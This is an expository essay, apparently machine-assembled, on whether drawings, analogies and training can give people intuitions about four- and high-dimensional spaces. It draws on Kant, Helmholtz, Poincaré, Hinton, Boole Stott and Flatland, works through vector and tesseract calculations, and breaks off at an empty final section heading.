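# Can pictures and analogies give people intuitions about high-dimensional spaces?

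## What an intuition about a high-dimensional space would be

A high-dimensional space is one in which specifying a point takes many numbers, from dozens to many thousands. Mathematicians, statisticians and people who build machine-learning systems regularly work in such spaces, and they rely on drawings, analogies and three-dimensional mental pictures. People disagree about whether these aids produce trustworthy intuitions or only a feeling of understanding, partly because they use the word "intuition" for several different things.

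### The geometry in small numbers

A dimension is one of the independent numbers needed to fix a point in a space. A point on a tabletop takes two numbers, and a point in a room takes three. The numbers don't have to be lengths. If a weather station records temperature, humidity, air pressure and wind speed at noon, the four readings fix a point in a four-dimensional space with one axis per instrument. A fifth reading that gave the same temperature in Fahrenheit would not add a dimension, because it could be calculated from the first. In real data, many coordinates can be partly predicted from others, which is why the effective dimension (the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably) is often far below the number of coordinates.

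The list can be any length. A passage from Jordan Ellenberg's book *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014), quoted in the forum question *Why do 3D mental pictures usually suffice for high-dimensional geometry?*, treats ten California temperatures as a point in ten-dimensional space. A photograph from a four-megapixel camera becomes a point in a space of four million dimensions, one for each pixel, and colour would add more.

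A vector is an ordered list of this sort, which one can read either as a point or as an arrow to that point from the origin, where every coordinate is zero. Distance between two points comes from Pythagoras's theorem, applied over and over. Take (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 5, 8). Their coordinates differ by 1, 2, 2 and 4. The first two differences give a distance of √(1² + 2²) = √5. The third runs at a right angle to both, so the theorem applies again and gives √(5 + 2²) = 3, and with the fourth it gives √(9 + 4²) = 5. For n coordinates the recipe is the same: square the n differences, add them up and take the root. At no point does anyone have to see the fourth direction. It is enough to grant that it is perpendicular to the other three. (With the weather station there is a catch. The distance between two days depends on the units, and anyone who switches from hectopascals to pascals will find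 that pressure swamps everything else.)

To find the dot product of two vectors, we multiply their matching coordinates and add the results. Dividing the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them. For (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), the dot product is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and both lengths are 2, so the cosine is 1/2 and the angle is 60 degrees. If the second vector is (1, 1, −1, −1) instead, the dot product is 0, so the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the vectors are orthogonal. Vectors at an angle close to 90 degrees are near-orthogonal.

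A rotation turns a space about the origin without changing any distance or angle or producing a mirror image. A quarter turn in the first two axes sends (3, 4, 5, 6) to (−4, 3, 5, 6), and the length stays √86. In three dimensions, a turn like this leaves a line, the axis, in place. In four, it leaves a whole plane in place, which already sounds odd. There are also more ways to turn as dimensions are added, because each pair of axes gives one, and there are three pairs in three dimensions, six in four and 499,500 in a thousand.

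A basis is the set of axes used to measure a vector's coordinates, and the choice of axes is free. The point (3, 1) has those coordinates on the usual horizontal and vertical axes. On axes tilted by 45 degrees, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), the same point has coordinates of about 2.83 and 1.41. Its distance from the origin is √10 either way. Because changing the axes changes the coordinates without moving the point, a pattern in the coordinates may be partly due to the choice of axes.

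Slices and projections are the two standard ways to draw a high-dimensional object on a page. A slice is the part of the object that lies in a chosen lower-dimensional flat space. For example, the four-dimensional ball of radius 5 consists of all points within 5 of the origin. Its slice where the fourth coordinate equals 3 is an ordinary ball of radius 4, and its slice where the fourth coordinate equals 5 is a single point. A projection is a shadow of the object, and the simplest kind drops a coordinate. The points (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 2, 3, 9) are 5 apart, but dropping the fourth coordinate sends both to (1, 2, 3).

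A picture of four-dimensional content always leaves something out. Every way of showing such content to a human eye has to reduce its dimension, as *Higher Dimensional Graphics* (2021) points out, and there is no natural way to do this for four dimensions. The optics of the eye determine how a three-dimensional scene falls on the retina, but nothing similar determines how a four-dimensional scene should. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, leave open which of the infinitely many possible projections is the most appropriate.

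### Four things that go by the name of intuition

In older philosophy, "intuition" tends to refer to seeing. In translations of Kant it stands for the German *Anschauung*, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics* (2015), applies to visual imagination and perception. In this sense, to have an intuition of a four-dimensional object is to have a mental image of it. *A Live Experience of Four-Dimensional Structure*, a journal article on the tesseract (the four-dimensional counterpart of the cube), reports that its flat outline can flip between as many as 28 three-dimensional readings, much as a line drawing of a box flips between two. The article treats this flipping as direct insight into four-dimensional structure. But each reading is three-dimensional, and a sceptic would dispute whether having them in succession adds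 up to an image of the whole. A reader commenting on the physicist Sean Carroll's blog post *Why Can't We Visualize More Than Three Dimensions?* also asked how anybody who had trained themselves to visualise a higher dimension could know that they had got it right.

People can perform a spatial task without calculating even while their image of the space stays wrong. Ogmen and colleagues give the example of glasses that turn the visible world upside down. People who wore them learned, with practice, to ride a bicycle through city streets, but in general they never came to see the world the right way up. *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* reports that people with three-dimensional cues judged the motion of four-dimensional cubes about as quickly and accurately as that of ordinary ones. This result is primarily about performance, and scores in the easier conditions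 were close to perfect for both kinds of cube, which may have hidden a difference. The participants' confidence did track their accuracy, which the study takes as a sign of some accompanying experience, but it would take a further argument to show that they had a four-dimensional image.

An intuition can also be a correct expectation about a space, which requires neither an image nor a skill. In three dimensions, two planes that cross must share a line, but in four dimensions they can meet at a single point. For example, the plane of points (x, y, 0, 0) and the plane of points (0, 0, z, w) share only the origin. Someone who has absorbed this will no longer expect two planes always to cross along a line, whatever they picture.

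People also say "intuition" for fluency with symbols. One of Carroll's three answers to the question of how to visualise more than three dimensions is that nobody has to, because manipulating abstract symbols is enough. A lecture on higher-dimensional spheres on the education site Nagwa compares this to a pilot flying through cloud on instruments. The line between symbols and pictures is less sharp than the comparison suggests, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts thinking with arrays of symbols as visual thinking too, and gives no criterion for distinguishing it from thinking with diagrams. Still, getting a dot product right by working it out on paper is no evidence that a person can judge without calculating.

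### Working intuition and how to test for it

The most useful notion for deciding whether pictures help is working intuition, the ability to judge new cases correctly without calculating, over a known range of questions. It resembles what D'Alessandro and Stevens, in *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, call mature intuition, a capacity for "fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference" about some subject. Working intuition requires less insight, since it need not point towards deep truths, and its range is explicit.

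Neither notion requires an image or any particular feeling, though this is contested. The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff thinks the essential feature of an intuition is how it feels: it strikes a person forcefully as being right. D'Alessandro and Stevens reply that intuitions vary a great deal in how they feel, and that one could in principle occur with no accompanying experience at all. Their view is the better one for this report's purposes, if only because wrong answers can feel right too.

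One of their cases shows how easily that happens. Over four interviews, Alexandria, a trainee mathematics teacher, reasoned about how the surface area of various shapes changes as their height grows. She imagined cutting the surface into strips of equal height and compared the strips. This worked for the cylinder, where each strip adds the same area, and for the cone, where each adds more than the last. It failed for the spherical cap, the piece of a sphere that grows from a point at the top into a hemisphere. Each strip of the cap adds the same area, about 63 square centimetres per centimetre of height on a sphere of radius 10 centimetres. Strips nearer the top are shorter around, but they lie flatter and are therefore broader, and the two effects cancel exactly. Because the sphere widens on the way down, Alexandria concluded that each strip adds more area than the last. Later in the interviews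 she reasoned from the formula for surface area and did better.

Her judgement was quick and fluent throughout. Anyone who had tested her only on cylinders and cones would have credited her with good intuition about surfaces, and for those surfaces she had it. The same danger arises for spaces beyond three dimensions, because a drawing is always more specific than the thing it represents (a drawn triangle must have particular angles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes), and a picture meant to represent any number of dimensions has only two or three in practice.

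Good evidence of working intuition would therefore be a person answering questions they have not practised, with too little time to calculate, and getting enough right to rule out luck. The likely shortcut should give the wrong answer on some of the questions, because shortcuts are a real problem in this research. Ogmen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved through a four-dimensional maze on a screen and then pointed back to where they had started. Wang later objected that people could solve the task with three-dimensional information alone. Feedback during training makes shortcuts more likely, since people may learn, knowingly or not, to use a simple cue that happens to go with the right answer.

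A shortcut that explains people's scores defeats the claim that their brains represent four-dimensional space. It does not defeat the weaker claim that people judge correctly over a certain range. If the shortcut works over that whole range, using it counts as having a working intuition, and the remaining question is where it stops working. First-person reports ("I can see it") are evidence about whether someone has an image, but they do little to settle either claim.

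### Four dimensions and five thousand

Mastering the fourth dimension mostly doesn't bring a person closer to an intuition about high-dimensional spaces, because the questions are different. Questions about four dimensions tend to be about particular shapes and movements, such as which face is opposite which, or where the exit of a maze is. A computer can display slices or shadows of these shapes, and a patient person can practise with them. Nobody practises mazes in five thousand dimensions, where the questions are usually about what is typical of distances, angles and volumes. A person would show intuition about such a space by repeatedly making good predictions before anyone had calculated the answers.

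Skill with the tesseract, the four-dimensional cube, also does little to prepare someone for the answers in much higher dimensions. In an ordinary cube, the long diagonal makes an angle of about 55 degrees with an edge. In the tesseract the angle is only slightly larger, at 60 degrees. In five thousand dimensions it is 89.2 degrees, so the diagonal is nearly orthogonal to each of the edges that add up to it.

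Spaces of five thousand dimensions are ordinary in machine learning. A neural network turns one vector into another using tables of numbers called weight matrices, and training adjusts those numbers. For instance, the table with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) turns the vector (1, 2) into (2, 7), because each output number is the dot product of one row with the input. The weights stay fixed after training, but for each input the network computes new lists of numbers, called activation vectors, at each of its layers, the successive stages of the calculation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a vector length of 5,120 for the larger version, which has 64 layers. Each fragment of text the model processes therefore corresponds, at each layer, to a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, while the model's roughly 32 billion weights together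 define one point in a far larger space. That vector length is typical. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) lists seven open models with vectors of between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, and DeepSeek's largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 7,168 and carries four such vectors side by side from layer to layer. Even Pythia-70m, a very small model with a vector length of 512, has nearly 26 million numbers in its vocabulary matrix, which has 50,304 rows according to the dimensions in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026).

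There are four views on what a person can hope to achieve in high-dimensional spaces, and someone can hold more than one of them. Some people think that nobody can picture a fourth dimension. In *Martin Davis on intuition*, the computer scientist Stephen Cook (1998) suggested that humans have an innate ability to visualise in three dimensions, which may be the reason. Others think that a person can learn to picture a fourth, because brains may be able to represent any number of dimensions and settle on three only because they develop in a three-dimensional world. Ogmen and colleagues take this possibility seriously. A third, more practical view is that two- and three-dimensional pictures are useful aids as long as somebody checks them by calculation. Ellenberg gives an optimistic version of this view when he writes that "this impoverished vision is usually enough". The fourth view is that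 expectations formed in three dimensions mislead in high ones, which the Nagwa lecture illustrates with a fact about spheres that analogies from two and three dimensions cannot explain.

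## The view that no one can picture a fourth dimension

People who say that nobody can picture a fourth dimension usually mean that nobody can form a mental image of a four-dimensional object the way most people can of a cube. They can still accept that mathematicians prove theorems about four-dimensional space, and even that some people answer questions about it quickly. Immanuel Kant gave early arguments for a limit of this kind. The clearest argument comes from Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist who rejected much of what Kant believed about geometry.

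### Kant's two explanations of three dimensions

In his first published work, a 1747 essay on "living forces", Kant tried to use physics to explain why space has three dimensions. *On Kant's First Insight into the Problem of Space Dimensionality* (Caruso and Moreira Xavier, 2009) quotes the main steps of his argument. Kant held that substances act on one another through forces. Without forces there would be no connection between substances, without connection there would be no order, and without order there would be no space. The law that the forces obey should therefore determine the properties of space, including its number of dimensions. Kant had in mind Newton's law, under which attraction weakens with the square of the distance.

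Modern physics usually reasons from the number of dimensions to the inverse-square law, the reverse of Kant's approach. In three dimensions, an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius. At twice the distance, the influence covers four times the area and is a quarter as strong. In four dimensions, the boundary of a ball grows with the cube of its radius, so at twice the distance the influence would be an eighth as strong. Kant's example of another law God could have chosen was the inverse cube, and he thought a different law would have produced a space with different dimensions. He called a science of all the possible kinds of space "the highest enterprise which a finite understanding could undertake in the field of geometry".

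The essay also applies the law to the mind. In the paraphrase given in *Swedenborg's Hidden Influence on Kant* (1993), our souls receive impressions according to the same inverse-square law, which is why we can't imagine a space of more than three dimensions. On this account, other spaces may well exist as separate worlds, and we can't imagine them because of the physics of our own. Kant was tentative about all of this and said he was ready to drop these ideas if he later found them defective. Caruso and Moreira Xavier argue that he explained only why extended bodies have three dimensions, not why space does. That makes little difference to the claim about imagination, because on their reading extended bodies are what make impressions on the soul. The claim's weakness is that, even if every impression arrives in three dimensions, the mind might still be able to build something else out of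 them.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised in 1787), Kant gives a different explanation. Experience only teaches how things have been so far, so if people had learned about space from experience, they could say only that nobody has yet found a space with more than three dimensions. But Kant thinks people know that space must have only three dimensions, and he uses this as an example of a necessary geometrical proposition. He concludes that the representation of space comes before experience, as the form in which human outer sense presents anything.

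If Kant is right, practice can't help people picture a fourth dimension, because practice only gives them more experience, and all outer experience has a three-dimensional form. He limits this claim to humans, since he thinks we can't judge whether other thinking beings have the same form of intuition. Some people have also cited him as an authority to argue that a fourth dimension doesn't exist, which is a further claim. The mathematician C. H. Hinton objected to this use of Kant in *The fourth dimension*.

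The difficulty for Kant is explaining how anyone could tell a necessary truth about space from a very old habit, because in either case a person who has never met an exception will find it hard to conceive of one.

### Turning a left hand into a right one

A left hand and a right hand can match in every length and angle, yet a left glove won't fit the right hand. Kant called such pairs incongruent counterparts, and over fifteen years he drew different conclusions from them. In 1768 he took them to support Newton's view that space exists independently of the things in it. He argued that if the first thing God created had been a single human hand, it would have had to be a left hand or a right hand, even with nothing else to compare it with. In 1770 he used them to argue that we grasp space by intuition, because concepts alone can't describe the difference between the two hands. By 1783 he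 was using them to argue that space belongs to our way of sensing and not to things in themselves.

In 1827 the mathematician August Ferdinand Möbius pointed out that a fourth dimension would allow a left hand to be turned into a right hand. He reached this by dimensional analogy, inferring what holds in one more dimension from how things change between the dimensions below. A paper letter L lying on a table can't be turned into its mirror image by sliding and rotating it on the tabletop, but anyone can pick it up and flip it over. The flip uses a third dimension that the tabletop doesn't have, so turning a hand into its mirror image should require a fourth.

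We can check this with coordinates by giving every point (x, y, z) of the hand a fourth coordinate of zero and rotating the hand in the plane of the third and fourth axes. After a turn through an angle θ, the point is at (x, y, z cos θ, z sin θ). A fingertip that starts at (1, 2, 3, 0) is at (1, 2, 0, 3) after a quarter turn and at (1, 2, −3, 0) after a half turn. Because this is a rotation, nothing stretches or tears. After the half turn, every fourth coordinate is zero again and every third coordinate has changed sign, as in a mirror reflection. Someone watching from ordinary space would see the hand disappear as soon as the turn began, except for the flat cross-section where z = 0. The whole hand would reappear at the half turn as its mirror image.

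This undermines the example of the solitary hand, because in a four-dimensional space the same hand could be turned either way and so would be neither left nor right. Whether two objects are incongruent therefore depends on how many dimensions the space around them has. Möbius himself wrote that such a space cannot be thought, and concluded that the two hands can't be made to coincide. Yet he had just worked out correctly what would happen in one. His remark is consistent with that reasoning if "thought" means "pictured".

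### Helmholtz's argument

Helmholtz, in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), needs neither a theory of the soul nor any necessary truths about space. His argument can be laid out as follows:

1. To picture something is to be able to imagine the whole series of sense impressions that one would have of it.
2. People can imagine impressions like those they have had, or with parts of them taken away, but not impressions that resemble nothing in their experience.
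3. The human senses give impressions of three dimensions at most.
4. A movement in a fourth direction would be something completely new, and not a modification of anything in those impressions.

Therefore, nobody can picture a fourth dimension.

Helmholtz asks the reader to suppose that intelligent beings live on a surface and perceive nothing outside it. They would know that a moving point traces a line and that a moving line traces a surface. But they could not picture what a surface traces when it moves out of itself, just as we cannot picture what a solid would trace if it left our space. He compares both cases to that of a person born blind, who can understand a general description of colours but has no idea how they look.

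Helmholtz thought people could picture some unfamiliar spaces. Mathematicians had recently described curved three-dimensional spaces in which some of Euclid's axioms fail. In a pseudospherical space, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and many lines can pass through a point beside a line without ever meeting it. Helmholtz worked out what a visitor from our space would see there. The most distant objects would look only, say, a hundred feet away. As the visitor walked towards them, they would swell, more in depth than in width, while the things behind him shrank. Two lines that looked parallel would turn out to spread apart as he followed them. A suitable lens gives much the same views in ordinary space, and Helmholtz expected the visitor to adjust within hours, as people do to new spectacles. In a spherical space, where straight lines return to their starting points,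 the strangest sight would be the back of the visitor's own head, which would fill the background in every direction.

These impressions are all of familiar kinds, and only their order is strange. This is why Helmholtz thought that people can picture curved space, by his definition, but not a fourth dimension. He argued against Kant that if people can picture spaces in which Euclid's axioms are false, the axioms can't come from a fixed form of human intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* counts the proof that people can visualise spaces other than Euclid's among the century's most significant developments in physics and the philosophy of science. Helmholtz agreed with Kant that the number of dimensions people can picture is limited, but he attributed the limit to our bodily organisation.

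### Whose impressions?

Helmholtz's definition of picturing has a gap. If a four-dimensional ball of radius 5 passed through our space, we would see a point grow into an ordinary ball of radius 5, then shrink to a point and vanish. Anyone can imagine that series of impressions, so by his definition anyone can picture the event. Helmholtz would presumably answer that this is only how the event looks from inside our space. One of his surface-beings might watch a disc grow and shrink and still have no idea how a ball looks to us.

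But these impressions would have to be those of a creature that lives in four dimensions, which would need different eyes. Our retinas are surfaces, but one reader commenting on Sean Carroll's *Why Can't We Visualize More Than Three Dimensions?* reasoned that a retina in four dimensions would have to capture three-dimensional projections. A square picture a thousand dots wide has a million dots, while a cubic picture of the same width has a billion. Another reader pointed out that the creature could see the inside of any solid object and read the books on a shelf without opening them.

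It is very plausible that no human can imagine having eyes like that. This conclusion is less interesting than it first seemed, because we can't imagine a bat's hearing very well either, and nobody infers from this that we can't picture the cave. People who claim to picture four-dimensional space mostly mean that they can combine its slices or shadows into a single coherent image. Helmholtz's argument doesn't clearly rule that out.

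One of Carroll's explanations for answering "You can't" is that our imaginations aren't good enough to place us in a world so different from ours. He tried to imagine being a Flatlander, an inhabitant of a two-dimensional world, and got as far as a line flickering with colours, but he still imagined darkness around it. Helmholtz had said that thinking away perceptions is easy. If Carroll's experience is typical, removing a dimension is hard too, so the difficulty of picturing a fourth can't come only from a lack of suitable impressions.

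Carroll also suggests that visualising takes up three-dimensional space in the brain, which leaves no room for a fourth dimension. He acknowledges a problem with this idea, which is that the visual cortex is effectively two-dimensional, yet we can visualise three dimensions. He offers both suggestions tentatively and leaves open whether practice or some intervention in the brain could let people picture a fourth. One reader gave a neural version of Helmholtz's argument that avoids the problem with the visual cortex. Imagining an object activates many of the same brain regions as seeing it, and no human sense perceives four-dimensional objects, so there is nothing to reuse when we try to imagine one. This is a reasonable guess about the mechanism, but it assumes that those regions can reproduce only the kinds of thing the senses have already supplied.

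### The flat retina

One objection to the claim that our senses give us three dimensions is that each retina receives a flat image. Ogmen and colleagues describe how the brain constructs a three-dimensional scene from these two images, using the small differences between them, the way near things shift more than far things when the head moves, and cues such as perspective and shading. If the brain can add one dimension to what the eye receives, perhaps it could add two.

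This refutes a crude version of the premise, that we simply see depth directly. It is a weaker objection to Helmholtz's version, which covers all the senses and the movements of the body. The cues to depth exist because objects really are at different distances. A baby who reaches for a toy and misses can find out that it misjudged the distance, but no such experience corrects mistakes about a fourth direction. The difference shows up in drawings, where a flat outline of a cube looks solid at once but, as Ogmen and colleagues note, a flat outline of a tesseract produces no comparable impression of four dimensions.

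The objection does change the kind of limit Helmholtz can claim. He attributed it both to the structure of our organs and to the experiences we get through them. If the limit comes mostly from experience, it might be overcome by a different upbringing, or by years of using a computer that displays four-dimensional scenes and responds to the user's movements. Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis*, thought that someone who devoted a lifetime to it might succeed in representing the fourth dimension. Laboratory results on trained people are still disputed. The premises therefore don't support a conclusion as strong as "no one can." Helmholtz's own wording also shifts, from "very difficult" to imagine in one place to "quite unable to represent" in another.

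### How three-dimensional is ordinary imagery?

Another objection is that the standard is too high, because our images of three-dimensional things don't meet it either. Two eyes provide something close to a flat picture with a distance attached to each point, which describes the surfaces of things but not their insides. Someone who pictures a mountain probably pictures its outside, with no particular rock anywhere below. Most people can picture an orange cut in half, but the cut face is another surface, and it's much harder to picture every seed and every wall between the segments in place at once. A cloud whose density varies from point to point has no surface to picture instead. We also seem to judge volume poorly. A ball with twice the volume of another is only about 26 per cent wider, and it doesn't look twice as big. The physicist Ernst Mach, in *Space and Geometry* (1906), had already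 distinguished the space we perceive from the space of geometry and called them considerably different.

Some people report richer imagery. Some who have peeled a lot of oranges say they can easily picture the inside, and someone who has spent decades climbing a persimmon tree to prune it may have a detailed image of how its branches fill the space. Others do better with structures they can imagine walking through. When shown two balls, one with about 2.3 times the volume of the other, some people guessed a ratio between 2 and 3, in one case by imagining how much each ball would weigh. These are a few people's reports about themselves, and most were not checked, but they suggest that unfamiliarity explains much of the difficulty of picturing the inside of an orange.

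That weakens the comparison with four dimensions. A person with a patchy image of an orange can cut the orange open and fill in the missing parts, which all fit into a space the person already knows how to move around in. More slices of a tesseract don't supply the missing direction in the same way. Still, the comparison shows that Helmholtz's "whole series" of impressions can't be the test for picturing something, because hardly anyone could pass it even for an orange. By a looser test, someone with a partial but well-organised image of a tesseract is arguably picturing it.

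### What would follow if nobody could

Even if the argument is sound and no one can ever picture a four-dimensional object, our knowledge of such objects would be unchanged. Helmholtz, who thought the argument sound, recommended doing geometry by algebra because calculation removes the danger of mistaking a habit of perception for a necessity of thought. His comparison with blindness supports the same conclusion. He describes colours as a three-dimensional system, since each can be represented as a mixture of three primary colours in definite amounts. A person born blind can learn those amounts and use them to work out which mixtures match, without knowing what red looks like.

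Even if no one could picture a fourth dimension, people could still have working intuition about it. Someone who understands Möbius's half turn can say straight away that it would turn a left shoe into a right shoe, and that a second half turn would restore it, without knowing what the shoe would look like during the turn.

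## The view that four-dimensional intuition can be learned

If people can't picture a fourth dimension because they have no experience of one, the right experience might help. Around 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described what such an experience would have to be like. The British mathematician Charles Howard Hinton used coloured cubes to try to provide it. Alicia Boole Stott, who had never studied mathematics, became good enough at slicing four-dimensional solids to make discoveries about them. Hinton and Boole Stott both relied on dimensional analogy, which often gives correct answers but fails in some simple cases.

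### A different education

Poincaré begins with how we can tell that an object has moved rather than changed in some other way. If a red ball drifts to the left, we can return its image to the same place on the retina by turning our eyes, but if the ball turns blue, no movement of ours brings back the red. Poincaré calls the changes that our own movements can undo "displacements", and he takes geometry to be the study of how displacements combine. He concludes that we have no direct sense of space, only many learned links between movements and sensations. In *The Relativity of Space*, he compares these links to a distribution board that connects each alarm to the movements that would deal with it. Two objects are in the same place if the same arm movement would reach both.

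For example, we judge depth partly by the effort of focusing our eyes and partly by how far they turn inwards, and in our world these two sensations always agree. Poincaré imagines a world where light passes through materials that make them vary independently. Someone who grew up there would need four numbers to describe each point they saw (two for its position on the retina, one for focus and one for the turning of the eyes), and would think of visual space as four-dimensional.

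His main argument uses pictures. A geometer can draw a four-dimensional object in perspective from several viewpoints, and each drawing is at most three-dimensional, so anyone can picture it. Suppose we saw these views one after another and felt a particular muscular sensation each time one view replaced another. If the changes combined as the movements of a rigid four-dimensional body do, we would have as much reason to speak of four dimensions as we now have to speak of three. We would have a lot to learn, because a rigid body in four dimensions has ten independent movements (sliding along four axes and turning in six planes), compared with six in our space (sliding along three axes and turning in three planes).

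Poincaré's argument is a good reply to Helmholtz, because his series of views, like the views in curved space, consists of familiar kinds of impression in an unfamiliar order. Helmholtz could still object that these are the views someone with a flat retina would have when visiting four-dimensional space, whereas a native of that space would have a three-dimensional retina. Poincaré accepts this, and claims only that we can represent the fourth dimension to ourselves "in this sense".

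The argument doesn't show that any actual person could learn four-dimensional intuition. Poincaré thought that people inherit many of the links, since newborn babies already show traces of them. As evidence that the links can still change, he mentioned hunters who learn to shoot fish under water by instinct, even though refraction makes the fish appear higher than they are. But the hunters only corrected their aim within a space they already knew, which is much easier than adding a direction to it.

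### Hinton's coloured cubes

Hinton thought that the only way to find out whether people could learn four-dimensional intuition was to try. In *The fourth dimension* he starts from a weakness in how people picture ordinary objects. Suppose you have a block of small cubes, each with a different marking, and have learned where each one is. If you turn the block about a diagonal, you will probably lose track of them. You can work out the new positions by a rule, but you don't know them intuitively. Hinton proposed naming every cube and studying the block in many positions until turning it no longer caused confusion. De Freitas (2017) explains in *Digital Mazes and Spatial Reasoning* that he wanted people to rid themselves of the conventions of left and right and of up and down, a process he called "casting out the self".

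The names work like coordinates. In a block of 27 cubes, the first letter gives the height (n for the bottom layer, t for the middle and l for the top). The second gives the position from far to near (e, a or i), and the third gives the position from left to right (n, t or l again). The cube at the bottom, far left is "nen", and the one above it is "ten". For a block of 81 tesseracts, Hinton added an e, a or i to the front of the name to give the position in the fourth direction.

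Hinton used the same names, with an initial s added, for the parts of a single tesseract. If the middle layers of the block swell until the outer layers have no thickness, a middle letter means that a part extends in that letter's direction, and an outer letter means that it lies at one end. "Senin" has no middle letters after the s, so it is a corner. "Senat" has two and is a square, "setat" has three and is a cube, and "satat" has four and is the whole interior.

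The colours record only the directions in which a part extends. Red stands for up, for example, and the square "senat", which extends towards the observer and to the right, is light yellow. Corners extend in no direction and have no colour, which Hinton called "null". Parallel parts share a colour, so he recommended learning the names as well, until each name called up a coloured image of its part. (Using colour as a coordinate, so that a change of shade shows a distance in the fourth direction, is a different idea.)

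Hinton then proposed what he called a "crucial experiment". We can perceive a four-dimensional object only as a series of solid slices, and cutting the object in another direction gives another series. Hinton would credit someone with a four-dimensional intuition if, given one series, they could construct another directly, without using a rule. He thought his own results gave "indications of such an intuition", but he did not like to say so with certainty because he might well be mistaken.

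The experiment is well designed in that it requires a performance and not just a feeling, so it comes close to testing working intuition. But Hinton was both the subject and the examiner, and after years of practice he may not have been able to tell a direct intuition from a rule that had become automatic. He also concluded too much from it. Influenced by Plato, he supposed that the soul already has four-dimensional experience and that the cubes merely awaken it. Yet he admitted that the common-sense explanation of his skill with ordinary blocks was that he had learned it through sight and touch, and the same explanation would cover any skill with tesseracts.

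### Boole Stott's slices

Boole Stott's work provides better evidence, because other people could check it. According to *Visualizing Polytopes in Four Dimensions* (Borade and Gleason, 2017), she began studying four-dimensional geometry after meeting Hinton and contributed to his books. She mainly studied polytopes, the counterparts of polygons and polyhedra in higher dimensions, especially regular ones, whose parts are all alike.

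Polo-Blanco's *Regular and Semi-Regular Polytopes* describes how Alicia Boole Stott worked out which regular polytopes could exist in four dimensions. Suppose the cells of a polytope, the solids that bound it, are all cubes, and a slice close to one corner cuts every edge that meets there. The slice cuts each cube at that corner in a triangle, just as slicing the corner off a block of cheese leaves a triangular face. The slice is therefore a regular solid with triangular faces, which must be a tetrahedron with 4 faces, an octahedron with 8 or an icosahedron with 20. So 4, 8 or 20 cubes must meet at the corner. But eight cubes around a point already fill ordinary space, leaving no gap to fold them into a fourth dimension, and twenty don't fit. Only four cubes can work, and they give the tesseract. The same reasoning with other cells shows that there are at most six regular polytopes in four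 dimensions. Proving that all six exist requires constructing them.

She also worked out what successive slices of these polytopes look like. The largest has 600 tetrahedral cells and 120 corners. In *On Certain Series of Sections of the Regular Four-Dimensional Hypersolids* (1900), Boole Stott moves a three-dimensional space through it in steps and finds the shape of each slice. After the central slice, the earlier ones repeat in reverse order. She made models of the slices and coloured their faces, which she found made the symmetry more obvious. Her counts of the tetrahedra of each colour add up to the full 600.

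She also made new discoveries. In 1910 she became the first person to list and describe all 45 semiregular polytopes, according to Agnes Scott College. For more than 20 years she worked with Pieter Schoute, a professor of geometry at Groningen, who brought analytical methods to their work.

Boole Stott very likely had working intuition about these four-dimensional solids, but it's harder to say whether she had mental images of them. Polo-Blanco credits her with an unusual ability to visualise the fourth dimension, though he also points out that her method doesn't require it. You can find the slices of a tetrahedron by unfolding it into four flat triangles and drawing the cuts on those, without imagining the solid. Boole Stott did the same one dimension up, using four-dimensional solids unfolded into ordinary space. Her results show that she could reason reliably from three-dimensional pictures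 to four-dimensional facts, which is arguably more useful than having mental images of the solids.

### From Flatland to the tesseract

The best-known example of dimensional analogy is Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884), whose narrator, a Square, lives in a plane. A Sphere visits him by passing through the plane, and the Square sees a point appear, grow into a circle, shrink and vanish. Similarly, if a four-dimensional ball crossed our space, we would see a point appear, grow into a three-dimensional ball, shrink and vanish.

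The analogy works here because each added dimension only adds one squared term to the inequality that defines the slice. Suppose the visitor has radius 5 and its centre is 3 units from the world it is crossing. If it is a disc crossing a line, the slice is the set of points with x² + 3² ≤ 25, a segment that reaches 4 units to either side. If it is a ball crossing a plane, the slice is x² + y² + 3² ≤ 25, a disc of radius 4. If it is a four-dimensional ball crossing our space, the slice is x² + y² + z² + 3² ≤ 25, a ball of radius 4.

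Later in the novel, the Square argues that there must be a fourth dimension. A moving point makes a line with 2 ends, a moving line makes a square with 4 corners, and a moving square makes a cube with 8, so a moving cube must make a figure with 16 corners. The Sphere, who had used the same kind of argument to teach him about the third dimension, finds the idea of a fourth inconceivable.

The Square is right about the corners, but three numbers are weak evidence for a pattern, so it is safer to find the rule that produces them. When a shape moves one unit in a new direction, each of its parts leaves a copy at the start and another at the end, and sweeps out a part with one more dimension. A moving corner sweeps out an edge, a moving edge sweeps out a square, and so on. To count the edges of the new shape, we therefore double the old number of edges and add the old number of corners. We can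 count the other parts in the same way.

| Shape | Corners | Edges | Squares | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Line segment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Tesseract | 16 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

This gives the tesseract 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges, 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 squares, and 2 × 1 + 6 = 8 cubes.

We can confirm the numbers without imagining any movement. Let each of the four coordinates run from 0 to 1. A corner has every coordinate at 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Along an edge, one coordinate varies and the other three stay at 0 or 1, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 edges. The same calculation applies to Hinton's names. Each of the four letters after the s has three possible values, which gives 3⁴ = 81 names, one for each of the 16 corners, 32 edges, 24 squares and 8 cubes, and one for the interior.

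### Slicing, projecting and unfolding

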